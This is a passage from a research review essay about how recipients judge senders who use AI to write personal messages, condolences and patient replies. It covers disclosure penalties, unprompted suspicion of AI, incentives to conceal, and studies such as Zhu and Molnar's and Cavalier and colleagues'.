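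Most participants were paid online recruits or students who could read a reply, rate it and leave. Some described real difficulties, but few of the experiments involved anything like a crisis or a recent death. The experiments also tend to measure reactions within minutes, before a recipient could reread the message, reply to it or discover its source. Learning after a month that a treasured note came from an AI is a different experience from seeing a label first.

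Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested a longer exchange. Students spent about 15 minutes trading answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared. When students thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real human partners. An AI label reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it, and students who saw the label wrote shorter answers.

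The AI's advantage seemed to come from disclosing more personal details, but it was writing as students it had invented. Someone sending an AI-written message can't honestly gain an advantage that way, because the personal details in it should be true of the sender. The study also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among those most likely to need support online.

The most serious limit of these experiments is that they usually credit the message to either a person or an AI, whereas someone who drafts with an assistant has chosen to write, explained the situation and perhaps changed the result. Reis and colleagues (2024) ran a rare test of a mixed label in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Readers considered advice credited to "human + AI" no more empathic than advice credited to AI alone. Kirk and Givi, by contrast, found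 a weaker negative reaction to emotional business messages when AI had only edited them.

The difference may come from what the labels reveal, since "human + AI" is as ambiguous as Vanderbilt's credit line. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues used standard labels in their experiments, so their results can't show how a recipient would take a friend's own account of what the AI did and why he wanted help.

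## How people judge a friend or partner who used AI for a personal message

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already testing how using AI to write a message affects people's opinion of the sender. In *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (2022), Liu, Mittal and colleagues used imagined scenarios to study emails, including invitations and condolences. Both normally make a sender seem warmer, but according to Khadpe and colleagues, participants thought the senders less warm when the emails appeared to be AI-assisted. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they knew the hosts had used AI to write their profile greetings.

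Later experiments varied how much of the message the AI had supposedly written and how the sender had used it. They also tested whether people see the sender as cold or are just less sure that the sender is warm.

### When readers learn how much the AI wrote

Most labels show only that AI was involved, but Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) also gave readers a percentage in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Each of their 261 Japanese participants read four of 18 texts and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had "generated or edited" between 0% and 100% of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for the same ratings again. The percentages were made up, because GPT-4o had written every text and the researchers had only translated and corrected them. The analysis uses 990 before-and-after comparisons, five for each combination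 of text and percentage.

Three of the texts were interpersonal: an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. The researchers compared these with three factual texts: an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a tutorial.

| Quality of the author | Coefficient for interpersonal writing | Shift per statement, factual text | Shift per statement, interpersonal text |
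|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | −3.05 | −0.41 | −0.92 |
| Trustworthiness | −2.00 | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Likability | −3.80 | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| Competence | +1.85 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

Each coefficient is the difference between interpersonal and factual writing in how much the rating changed after disclosure. Participants rated six statements for each quality (seven for likability) from −3 to +3. The coefficients appear to be in total points, so the −3.05 for caring is about half a point per statement. The last two columns combine the published coefficients to estimate the shift when the researchers attributed half the text to AI. These estimates are valid only if the researchers measured the AI share in standard deviations, as the standard errors suggest.

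On these estimates, perceived competence fell for both kinds of text, and the +1.85 means that it fell less for letters. Nakano and colleagues describe this as AI use having "boosted" perceived competence in interpersonal writing. Perhaps competence fell less because people don't read a get-well letter for its expertise. Of the 144 comments in which participants questioned an author's credibility or expertise, only seven concerned interpersonal texts.

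For every kind of text, ratings fell further as the disclosed AI share rose, but the extra loss for interpersonal writing didn't grow significantly with the share. Caring ratings for letters stayed about half a point below those for factual texts. That is about as much as ratings fell when another third of a factual text was attributed to AI.

The gap may not be constant. The 95% confidence interval ranges from ratings of caring falling about 25% more slowly for letters than for factual texts as the AI share rises, to falling about 60% faster. A constant gap would also be odd at 0%, where participants learned that a person had written everything and there was no AI use to object to.

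One possible explanation is that the first few AI-written sentences cause most of the drop in how people judge the sender, and a linear model spreads this sudden drop across the whole range. A participant who learned that AI had contributed 10% of an apology wrote that using it "even just a little" made them question the author's sincerity. Another possible explanation is that the letters probably seemed more caring to begin with, so opinions of their authors had more room to drop. The first explanation would be worse for a sender who used AI for only a sentence or two.

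The researchers classified the apology as persuasive writing, along with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. The figures for interpersonal writing therefore leave out one of the most personal texts in the study.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons why they changed their ratings. In 29 of the 155 comments on the interpersonal texts, participants objected that AI was inappropriate for such writing, and in 22 they described a loss of human feeling. They complained about a lack of effort or personal control in only 10. One participant who read the hospital letter at 30% AI "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". But in 55 comments, participants described the AI as appropriate help, praised what it had added or admired its abilities.

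Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher marked authors down less for using AI, though the kind of writing had a larger effect. In the food delivery experiment, by contrast, people familiar with generative AI were more critical of AI-written sympathy. Familiarity may make people more forgiving of a person who uses AI than of a company that automates its sympathy.

The before-and-after design may exaggerate the changes, because participants who rate the same author twice, with a statement about AI in between, get a strong hint about what the researchers expect to matter. The design is also closer to finding out about the AI after reading a friend's message than to reading a note attached to it.

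### An honest sender who only asked for ideas

A recipient who sees only a percentage doesn't know why the sender wanted help or what the sender did with it. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, tested more sympathetic cases. In six preregistered studies, 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They often thought less of people who used AI, especially for personal tasks, and thought less of the work too.

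Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the message was of high quality. According to the University of Kent's summary of the research, this also held when the person finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

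Gonzales's *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul* describes the most sympathetic case, a person who used AI only for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its text and was open about the process. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated this person as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. For code and recipes, participants thought the person had made less effort, but didn't rate them as less moral or less warm.

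This result suggests that people think less of a friend who discloses using AI even when the friend gives a good explanation, such as "I asked ChatGPT for ideas and then wrote this myself." That friend has done about as much as a person can while still using AI.

Gonzales compares someone who collaborated with AI and was honest about it with someone who used no AI, but not with someone who copied a draft. Honesty and personal effort could therefore still reduce the penalty considerably, even if they don't remove it. People deciding how to use AI would want to know how those two uses compare. To decide whether to admit to it, they would also want to know how others judge someone who gets caught.

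Claessens and colleagues argue that people value effort partly because less effort suggests that the words are less authentically the sender's own and that the sender cares less about the task. If using AI suggests that someone cares less, it counts against them, which goes further than the first section's argument that a quick message makes it harder to tell caring friends from indifferent ones.

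### Weaker evidence of warmth, or evidence of coldness

Khadpe and colleagues argue instead that an AI label makes any message, kind or hostile, weaker evidence of the sender's character, as the first section explained.

In the first study, 119 Americans imagined organising a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In one version, people at a meeting harshly criticise John's suggestions for the participant's plan, and John texts to apologise. In the other, they criticise the participant's suggestions for John's plan, and John texts to blame the participant. Half the participants saw an AI label with the message.

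The first section introduced the score that the researchers calculated from participants' answers, which they call signal validity:

signal validity for warmth = warm-person rating ÷ (warm-person rating + cold-person rating)

In an invented example, a participant rates how likely a warm person is to send the apology as 8 out of 9, and how likely a cold person is to send it as 2. The score is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.80, so the apology is strong evidence of warmth. With the AI label, the participant might change the ratings to 6 and 5, which lowers the score to 0.55.

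The same calculation shows how a label can make someone look less cold. If the unlabelled message of blame is rated 3 for a warm person and 6 for a cold one, its score is 0.33, which strongly suggests coldness. If the label changes those ratings to 4 and 5, the score rises to 0.44, which still suggests coldness, but less strongly. Khadpe and colleagues think people expect a cold person to blame others easily, so someone who needed help with the wording looks less naturally cold.

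In the study, the label lowered the average score for the apology from 0.75 to 0.50 and raised the score for blame from 0.39 to 0.50. If the ratings were true probabilities and a participant began at even odds, the plain apology would raise their confidence that John was warm to 75%, while the labelled one would leave it at 50%.

A second study, with 280 participants, added messages in which John thanks the participant or brags about his own contribution. This time participants rated John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

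| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The AI label made John seem less warm only when his message was kind. If people simply thought less of anyone who used AI, it would have done so for all four messages. What John wrote still affected how warm he seemed when the label was present. The apologetic John seemed about half a point warmer than the blaming John with the label, compared with 1.75 points without it.

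But the evidence that a label makes blame look warmer is weak. Neither of the small increases in the table was statistically significant (p = .40 for bragging and .57 for blame), nor was the rise for blame in the first study (p = .21). The researchers had predicted only that warmth would not fall. The second study's results are also compatible with a true drop in warmth of about a third of a point for either hostile message. When John bragged or blamed without a label, his warmth rating was close to 4, the middle of the scale, so there was little coldness for a label to reduce.

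Older research fits the theory better on this point. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study by Hohenstein and Jung (2020) in which people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly when they knew AI had helped write the messages.

Participants mostly explained John's behaviour generously. The researchers asked the 139 people who saw a label why he had used AI, and counted 145 mentions of a reason in their answers. Of these, 73 were about help with finding words, 30 about a sensitive topic and 22 about lack of time. Only 11 were about laziness and nine about a lack of regard for the other person. However, the label lowered John's average competence rating across the four messages from 4.70 to 4.09. People apparently thought he was bad at putting things into words, which is a milder criticism than not caring.

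This seems to conflict with the finding by Claessens and colleagues that AI users look lazier and less caring. The difference may come partly from the questions. People who are asked why a friend used AI will look for a plausible reason, but they may still rate the friend's effort lower when asked how hard the friend tried. The tasks also differed, and getting help with wedding vows is harder to excuse than getting help with a text about a neighbourhood fair.

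Nakano and colleagues' results give some support to both accounts. If an AI label weakens a text as evidence that its writer cares, it should affect the writer of a warm letter more than the writer of an encyclopedia entry, which would explain why perceived caring dropped more for letters. But people who wrote factual texts also came to seem less caring, even though a tutorial contains hardly any evidence of warmth to weaken. So people probably discount AI-assisted messages as evidence of caring and also think a little less of the people who send them.

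The accounts differ most over whether an AI-assisted condolence is better than none. If the label only weakens the evidence that the friend cares, people should still judge the friend more favorably than someone who stayed silent, or at worst equally. If using AI is itself a sign of not caring, they could judge the friend less favorably, as the PeerPen user who moderates a mental health community feared. Khadpe and colleagues' experiments can't show which account is right, because John always sends a message.

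### When AI advice looks like effort

Wan and Hwang found a much warmer reaction. They asked their 26 interviewees how they felt when other people used AI to communicate with them, and most saw it as a sign of effort. One said a partner's use of AI would show "a great deal of effort into understanding and maintaining our relationship". Another, Kelly, described learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. "It felt really warm," she said. "I almost wanted to cry right then."

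A minority disagreed. One interviewee called AI help "a perfunctory act". Another wanted people to get to know her through her own expressions, and thought someone using AI would be taking a shortcut in building a relationship with her.

These were mostly young Chinese people who asked AI for relationship advice themselves, which gave them a reason to defend the practice. They also knew from experience that getting a useful answer can take work, while people who have never tried may assume it takes a single click. Nationality could play a part, although Japanese, British and American participants in the experiments all rated senders lower for using AI.

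The interviewees mainly talked about advice, and many disliked AI wording in close relationships because it sounded artificial. They were happier to let AI write to a boss or a tutor, where they wanted to be polite and avoid mistakes. Their views therefore don't contradict experiments on drafted messages, but they do conflict with Claessens and colleagues' finding about the honest collaborator, who also wanted ideas and feedback rather than text to copy.

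The two groups may have been making different comparisons. In the experiment, the alternative was a person who wrote the love letter unaided, and asking an AI looks like a shortcut by comparison. Kelly was presumably comparing her mother's use of AI with years of awkward conversations in which her mother had found it hard to get closer to her, so asking an AI looked like an effort. A recipient who knows the sender well can tell which comparison is fair.

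People may also judge a sender less favorably for getting help from another person. Wan and Hwang cite an experiment by Liu, Kang and Wei (2024) in which people thought someone who used AI in a relationship had made less effort, which can lower satisfaction with the relationship. The experiment found no significant difference in satisfaction between advice from an AI and advice from people. If human help does count against the sender, some apparent dislike of AI is a wish that friends would work things out for themselves.

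A 2024 study is titled *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*. Even if AI help doesn't change how people see a text, it could still change how they see the sender. Khadpe and colleagues give the example of a hasty text full of typos, which can be annoying to read without making the sender seem less caring.

### Help with a second language or dyslexia

Some critics of AI in personal messages make exceptions. In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), Claessens and the artist Olivia Tai say that AI can be justified for couples who don't share a native language and for people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. Nakano and colleagues suggest that a sender who explains that AI helped with a language barrier may get a more sympathetic response, because the explanation draws attention to the effort of communicating in a foreign language.

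These are judgments about what recipients should accept or predictions about what they will accept, and neither is based on a test of such messages. Claessens's own research gives some reason to doubt them, since people judged AI users more harshly even when those users had good reasons for using AI. But a language barrier is a better excuse than most. Khadpe and colleagues argue that difficulty finding words makes someone seem less warm because people expect warm feelings to be easy to express. People don't expect that of someone writing in their third language, so needing help should reveal almost nothing about what the writer feels.

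A language barrier works best as an excuse for using AI when the sender still decides what to say. A woman who writes a condolence note in Portuguese and has an AI translate it into English has chosen its content herself. If she asks the AI to write the note from scratch in English, the language barrier explains why she needed help but not why she left the thinking to the AI. She could truthfully say "I used AI because English isn't my first language" in both cases, so the recipient couldn't tell from that explanation which she had done.

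### Guilt among senders

Senders seem to share some of the recipients' disapproval. Danielle Hass, a professor at Kennesaw State University, ran experiments in which people considered hypothetical cases of using AI for personal messages. "Everyone felt guilty," she told the Associated Press in an article carried by ABC News. People who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't, she said. She attributed the guilt to dishonesty, because people felt they were manipulating the recipient. Her February article with Givi and Kirk, *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (2026), acknowledges how tempting it can be to ask ChatGPT for romantic words. Givi and Kirk also ran the experiments on emotional business messages described earlier.

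If dishonesty causes the sender's guilt, telling the recipient about the AI should relieve it. But disclosure also makes the sender seem less warm and lowers the recipient's opinion of them. Senders who keep quiet usually avoid this, at least at first, because few recipients of a personal message consider that AI might have written it, according to research described by the University of Michigan.

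Guilt doesn't necessarily stop people either. Tai has set up a "confession box" for AI secrets more than a dozen times in American cities. One person wrote "I had AI write my breakup text," and another left a note about a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday. The notes can't show how common such guilt is, because people who saw nothing wrong with their AI-written messages had little reason to leave one.

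Hass is glad that people feel guilty, because she thinks guilt is a sign of wrongdoing in relationships. Guilt does suggest that senders expect the recipient to mind. But someone with dyslexia may feel just as guilty about using AI as someone who couldn't be bothered to write, and few would say they had done equal wrong. Sarah Newman, who worked with Tai at Harvard's metaLAB, proposes a more practical test for wedding vows, which is that people shouldn't use AI if they wouldn't be comfortable telling their partner about it.

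### Imagined friends and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fictional senders. Participants had never met John, and Nakano and colleagues asked people whether the author of a letter to somebody else "cares about me". Hass's participants imagined being the sender. Scenarios let researchers vary only the use of AI, but they also remove most of what a recipient would normally know about a friend. Khadpe and colleagues call for studies of live interactions to show whether people's responses differ as well as their judgments. Wan and Hwang want research that includes both people who use AI and the recipients of their messages.

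If a message matters only as evidence that the sender cares, we would expect the scenarios to overstate how much a label affects close friends. In the first section's invented example, a reader who began at even odds that the sender cared ended up 21 percentage points more confident after a condolence text that took twenty minutes than after one that took twenty seconds. If the reader has known the sender for years and starts out 95% confident, the slower text raises this to about 98% and the quicker one to about 96%. The gap shrinks to between two and three points because the reader was already nearly sure.

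Some real reactions are very different. Collins mentions a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. Before then, she presumably had little doubt that he loved her. She may have wanted the vows to be something he made for her, in which case confidence in his love wouldn't lessen the hurt. Or she may have minded that he hadn't told her. The experiments in this section mostly test how people react to a label saying that AI was used, whereas she found out after the wedding.

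Kelly also discovered the AI use rather than being told about it, and she was moved. Her mother had asked for advice about how to reach her, while the newlywed's partner had apparently delegated words that were supposed to be his own. Two stories can't establish that this difference caused the opposite reactions, and people with strong feelings are more likely to tell such stories. Researchers could test this with real pairs of friends by randomly assigning one of each pair to write alone, ask an AI for advice or send an edited draft, and then telling the other exactly what had happened. They could follow up some weeks later to check whether the disclosure had changed how the friends treated each other.

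## What recipients assume when nobody tells them

In most experiments so far, researchers told people who or what had written a message. A condolence text from a friend usually comes with no such information. Zhu and Molnar found that people who are told nothing about AI judge the sender as if no AI were involved.

### An email from Alex

In November 2024, 647 people in the United States each read one of four emails from someone called Alex: thanks from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing proposal. ChatGPT had written all four, and the researchers had edited them lightly for length. The survey's title mentioned only "social perceptions", so nothing pointed participants towards AI.

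Zhu and Molnar then randomly assigned participants to four groups. They told the first that Alex had written the text "word by word" without a chatbot, the second that a chatbot had generated all of it and Alex had changed nothing, and the third that it could be either. They told the fourth nothing about how the text was written. All four groups rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincere, trustworthy and thoughtful. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale where zero is the average for that email and one unit is the typical spread of the ratings.

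| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| AI wrote the email | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email liked Alex about as much as those who knew Alex had written it. Their ratings differed by 0.04, which is well within chance. The third group's lower rating shows that people mark a sender down when someone raises the possibility of AI, even without any evidence about the particular message.

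None of the four emails offers comfort. The closest is a thank-you from Alex, who has a broken leg, to the participant, who has been cooking and running errands for him for a month. One participant who was told that AI had written the email was hurt that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself". But in that scenario the recipient gave the help. Someone who has just lost a parent might read a friend's words more closely, or might be too upset to wonder who wrote them.

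### How likely people thought it was that AI wrote the email

The third group's ratings allow a rough estimate of how much people suspected AI. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader averages the two certain impressions, weighting each by how likely it seems:

impression when uncertain = (chance that Alex wrote it × impression if Alex wrote it) + (chance that AI wrote it × impression if AI wrote it)

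If p is the chance that AI wrote the email, the averages in the table give:

0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

The right-hand side simplifies to 0.39 − 1.33p, so p is 0.26 ÷ 1.33, or about 19.5%. With unrounded averages, Zhu and Molnar get 19.4%. For the friend's thank-you email alone, the figure is 18.4%.

The same calculation for the group that knew nothing gives a chance slightly below zero, which is impossible for a probability but means there was no sign of suspicion. The 95% confidence interval allows a chance of at most about 6%.

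The formula may understate what people privately suspected. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend of using AI could seem worse than wrongly trusting one. A reader might therefore think Alex quite likely used AI but still give them the benefit of the doubt.

Of the participants, 45.7% said they had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. Participants guessed that only 42.4% of Americans, and 34.0% of the people close to them, had ever done so. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people are naive about how common the practice is, especially among friends and family. Some of the gap could come from the sample, since people who take online surveys for money may use AI more than their friends do.

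The 19.4% figure is about one message, while the 45.7% is about people who had used AI at least once in a fortnight, so the gap between them doesn't show that the third group was far too trusting. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, so on a typical day about 16% of them sent something that AI had written or edited. As a guess about a randomly chosen message, 19.4% looks reasonable, though it might be too low for a long, polished thank-you email, which people are more likely to want help with. The ratings from the group that knew nothing are stronger evidence of naivety, because they imply a chance near zero.

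### Whether suspicion has grown

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months after the first, with 654 new participants and some more personal messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who knew nothing about the source again assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

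Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised the researchers. These users know from experience how easily a chatbot can produce a warm paragraph, but apparently don't apply that knowledge to the messages they receive. If personal experience doesn't make people wary, suspicion may not rise just because more people use AI.

Suspicion of AI rose on one crisis line. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between people in distress and the trained counsellors of an Indian helpline, who worked without AI. The researchers used a language model to find conversations in which the client suspected AI. The share of such conversations grew from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. In the 1,157 conversations the model found, 250 clients said they wanted a human, and two said they would prefer an AI.

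Clients tended to become suspicious when a counsellor left a question unanswered, repeated things, seemed impersonal or replied slowly. A busy human counsellor can easily do all of these. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the helpline's chats, although the helpline labels them as such.

The threefold rise is large, but about 97% of clients still voiced no suspicion at the end. Some may have had doubts and kept quiet. Those who did voice suspicion wondered whether they were talking to a machine, which is different from wondering whether a person had help with the wording. The helpline data end in March 2025, and Zhu and Molnar's second experiment took place only a few months later. It is not known how suspicious people are now, after more than a year of better models and wider use.

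### Suspected and actual use in live conversation

In a conversation, unlike a single email from an imaginary Alex, each reply affects the next. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue through a messaging app. The app gave some participants "smart replies", short responses suggested by Google's software that they could send with a tap. Participants knew whether they had the feature themselves, but not whether their partner did. On average, smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages.

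Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative they thought their partner was and the less warmth they felt towards them. This held even after the researchers accounted for the partner's actual use. But a partner's curt messages might have caused both the suspicion and the low ratings.

Actual use had the opposite effect. Friendlier people might use smart replies more, so the researchers relied on random assignment rather than comparing users with non-users. Having the feature made people use it much more, and their partners couldn't see who had it. If people whose partners had smart replies liked those partners more, the messages themselves must have made the difference. On this analysis, using more smart replies made a person seem more cooperative and made their partner feel closer to them. The partner also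 wrote back more positively.

Both effects could occur together because people were poor at guessing who had used AI. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect accuracy, so actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in people's guesses. Many participants enjoyed their partner's politeness without noticing that AI had supplied it, while others penalised partners they wrongly suspected of using AI. The pattern in these conversations resembles what Yin and colleagues found with Bing Chat, where AI wording helped but labelling it as AI hurt.

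These were brief suggestions in a debate between strangers. A recipient who wouldn't mind a tapped "Sounds great!" might feel betrayed by an AI-written condolence note.

### What people expect of themselves and of others

Even if recipients rarely suspect AI, they don't assume that other people are too scrupulous to use it. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed British and American adults examples of AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or video. In the American study, participants put the likelihood that others would use such tools at 71 out of 100, while those who answered for themselves put it at 40.

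People also thought they would mostly avoid tools they disapproved of, but were less confident that others would. Each 10 extra points of acceptability went with 7.8 extra points of expected use when people considered their own use, and 3.4 when they considered other people's.

This seems to contradict Zhu and Molnar, whose participants guessed that other people used AI less than they did themselves. Timing may explain the difference. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that Purcell and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used tools like ChatGPT, so participants were predicting their own behaviour and may have flattered themselves. The studies also asked about different people. Purcell and colleagues left "others" undefined, while Zhu and Molnar found that estimates of AI use were lowest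 for friends, relatives and close colleagues. Someone could therefore believe that people in general will use AI secretly without suspecting their own friends of it.

People also objected more to secrecy when something drew their attention to it. In the British study, participants rated both open and secret use of each tool, and found open use more acceptable (3.41 against 2.72 out of 5). In the American study, each participant judged only open or only secret use, and the gap was only about three points out of 100, not statistically significant. Recipients may care about concealment when they think of it, but an ordinary message gives them no reason to think of it.

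### The incentive to conceal

A sender who lets AI write a message and says nothing gets the credit for writing it. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, that credit amounted to 1.37 units on their scale, the difference between the group that knew nothing about how the email was written and the group that knew AI had written it. A sender who wrote the email personally gained nothing by saying so, because readers already assumed it. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate and polished "unless they admit that they used AI," and questioned why they would.

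In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that recipients help create this incentive without realising it. Their 547 participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how they would view a text with such a disclosure, they averaged 4.17, slightly above neutral. But in the same study, people who read a social media post trusted its author less if they learned that AI had helped (4.80 against 5.59). For a work email, the difference was small and not significant. A sender who asks a friend "would you mind if I used AI for this?" might therefore get a sincere answer that turns out to be wrong.

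Senders seem to respond to the incentive. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) didn't "tend to tell people" about using AI for emails, and another would "probably be ashamed to admit" it. Those who were open to disclosure mostly wanted to explain what the AI had done, because they feared a bare label would make people think they had done nothing themselves. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that writers lean towards not disclosing, while readers expect disclosure.

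People who don't disclose their use of AI are not always hiding it deliberately. Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work* describes research in which people thought they used AI for inspiration but that others had it do the task for them. A man who sees the AI's draft as a starting point for his condolence text may sincerely believe he has nothing to disclose. His friend might say that the AI wrote the text if someone else had done the same thing.

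If readers were more suspicious, senders would have more reason to disclose their use of AI, but mainly those who use it lightly. Suppose a sender who admits that AI tidied the grammar would score 0.10 on Zhu and Molnar's scale. By their formula, silence makes a better impression until readers think there is about a 22% chance that AI wrote the whole message, and above that, disclosure does. Silence always leaves some chance that a person wrote the message, so someone who sent an AI's draft unchanged gains by admitting it only if readers reward candour or punish concealment.

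In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when the summaries disclosed AI involvement. Perhaps these readers were already looking for signs of AI, and the disclosure let them focus on the content instead. Many of them also regarded disclosure as good professional practice. Neither reason applies easily to a grieving friend, who probably wasn't looking for signs of AI and has no professional norm to follow.

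Concealing AI use benefits the sender, but if enough people do it, part of the harm falls on others. Molnar suggests in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that readers may come to treat writing as weaker evidence of effort and character, as some employers already do with cover letters. That would be the "authorship spillover" that PeerPen's users feared. Molnar advises anyone who wants to seem heartfelt to call instead.

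### When the truth comes out later

Concealing the use of AI benefits a sender only if the recipient doesn't find out. Suppose disclosure would lower a friend's regard for the sender by 10 points, and exposure would lower it by 15. A sender who cared only about the friend's opinion would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. If exposure would lower it by 50 points, the threshold would drop to one in five. The incentive to disclose therefore depends heavily on how much more regard the sender loses when the friend finds out than when the sender tells them.

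No published experiment seems to have measured what recipients assume about undisclosed AI use in a message of comfort, or in any personal message between friends. The best evidence comes from work settings. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. People were trusted even less when a third party exposed their AI use, which Schilke calls "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned" in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, still reduced trust.

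Schilke and Reimann conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". That follows only if people who hide their AI use are fairly likely to be found out, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that they aren't when they use it for everyday messages.

The evidence from personal relationships is anecdotal. Wang and Luppi collected 26 accounts from people whose partners had used AI on them. Those who discovered it themselves tended to see earlier exchanges as inauthentic too, while reactions to voluntary disclosure were mixed. But the collection leans towards cases that caused trouble.

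Discovery also damages earlier messages, which is a good reason to expect it to do more harm than disclosure, even if the recipient isn't angry about the secrecy. Suppose a woman learns by accident that AI wrote her friend's last three texts, and now thinks there is an even chance that it wrote each older one. By Zhu and Molnar's formula, the impression from each older text falls from 0.39 to about −0.28, including texts that the friend wrote alone. If the friend had disclosed the AI use the first time, the woman would have had some reason to believe that the other messages were the friend's own.

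Lying about using AI probably makes things even worse. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment about companies in which people felt more betrayed by a firm that used AI and denied it (5.51) than by one that used AI and admitted it (5.06), a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But the firm in the experiment lied, whereas most senders of AI-written comfort don't mention AI at all.

A direct question removes that middle option. When clients of the Indian helpline asked whether they were talking to an AI, counsellors reassured them in 84% of cases, and more than half of those clients became less suspicious. When counsellors changed the subject instead, about half of the clients kept pressing, expressed frustration or left. The counsellors could truthfully say that no AI was involved, but a peer supporter who had been sending AI drafts would have to admit it, dodge the question or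 lie to someone in distress.

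## Clinicians' AI-drafted messages and the disclosure laws

Clinicians send AI-drafted messages too, and they have duties to their patients that a friend doesn't have. Professional bodies tell them to be open about using AI, and several recent laws require some senders to disclose it. But most of those laws exempt or don't cover messages that a person has read and chosen to send.

### Patients' reactions to AI-drafted replies

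American doctors now get so many messages through online patient portals that answering them contributes to burnout, and medical-record software companies have begun to offer AI drafts. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested such replies in a late 2023 survey of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Of its 2,511 members, 1,455 responded.

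Participants read up to three invented exchanges over three weeks. In each, a patient asked about a routine refill, a side effect, or a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies in their usual manner, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked but barely changed. As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, the researchers varied the label separately from the real author. Participants saw a line crediting the clinician, a line crediting AI, or no line.

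Participants preferred the AI's replies whatever the label. On five-point scales, they rated these replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. A label crediting AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a label crediting the clinician, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Most people were still satisfied in all three cases, with 82% satisfied when the label credited the clinician, 81% with no label and 78% when it credited AI. The first two figures are close, which fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise.

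The label lowered scores by about the same amount whoever had written the reply, so the two effects roughly add up. An honestly labelled AI reply should therefore score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled physician's reply (0.30 − 0.13). In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the two effects cancelled out. One possible reason for the difference is that physicians' usual replies are short, which made the AI's look better by comparison. Another is that a refill request leaves little room for feeling, and Rubin and colleagues found that labels hardly affect replies that only show understanding. If that were the reason, the label should have lowered scores more when the patient might have cancer. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant sign of this, but they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. The exchanges were also hypothetical, so no participant was waiting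 for an answer about their own scan.

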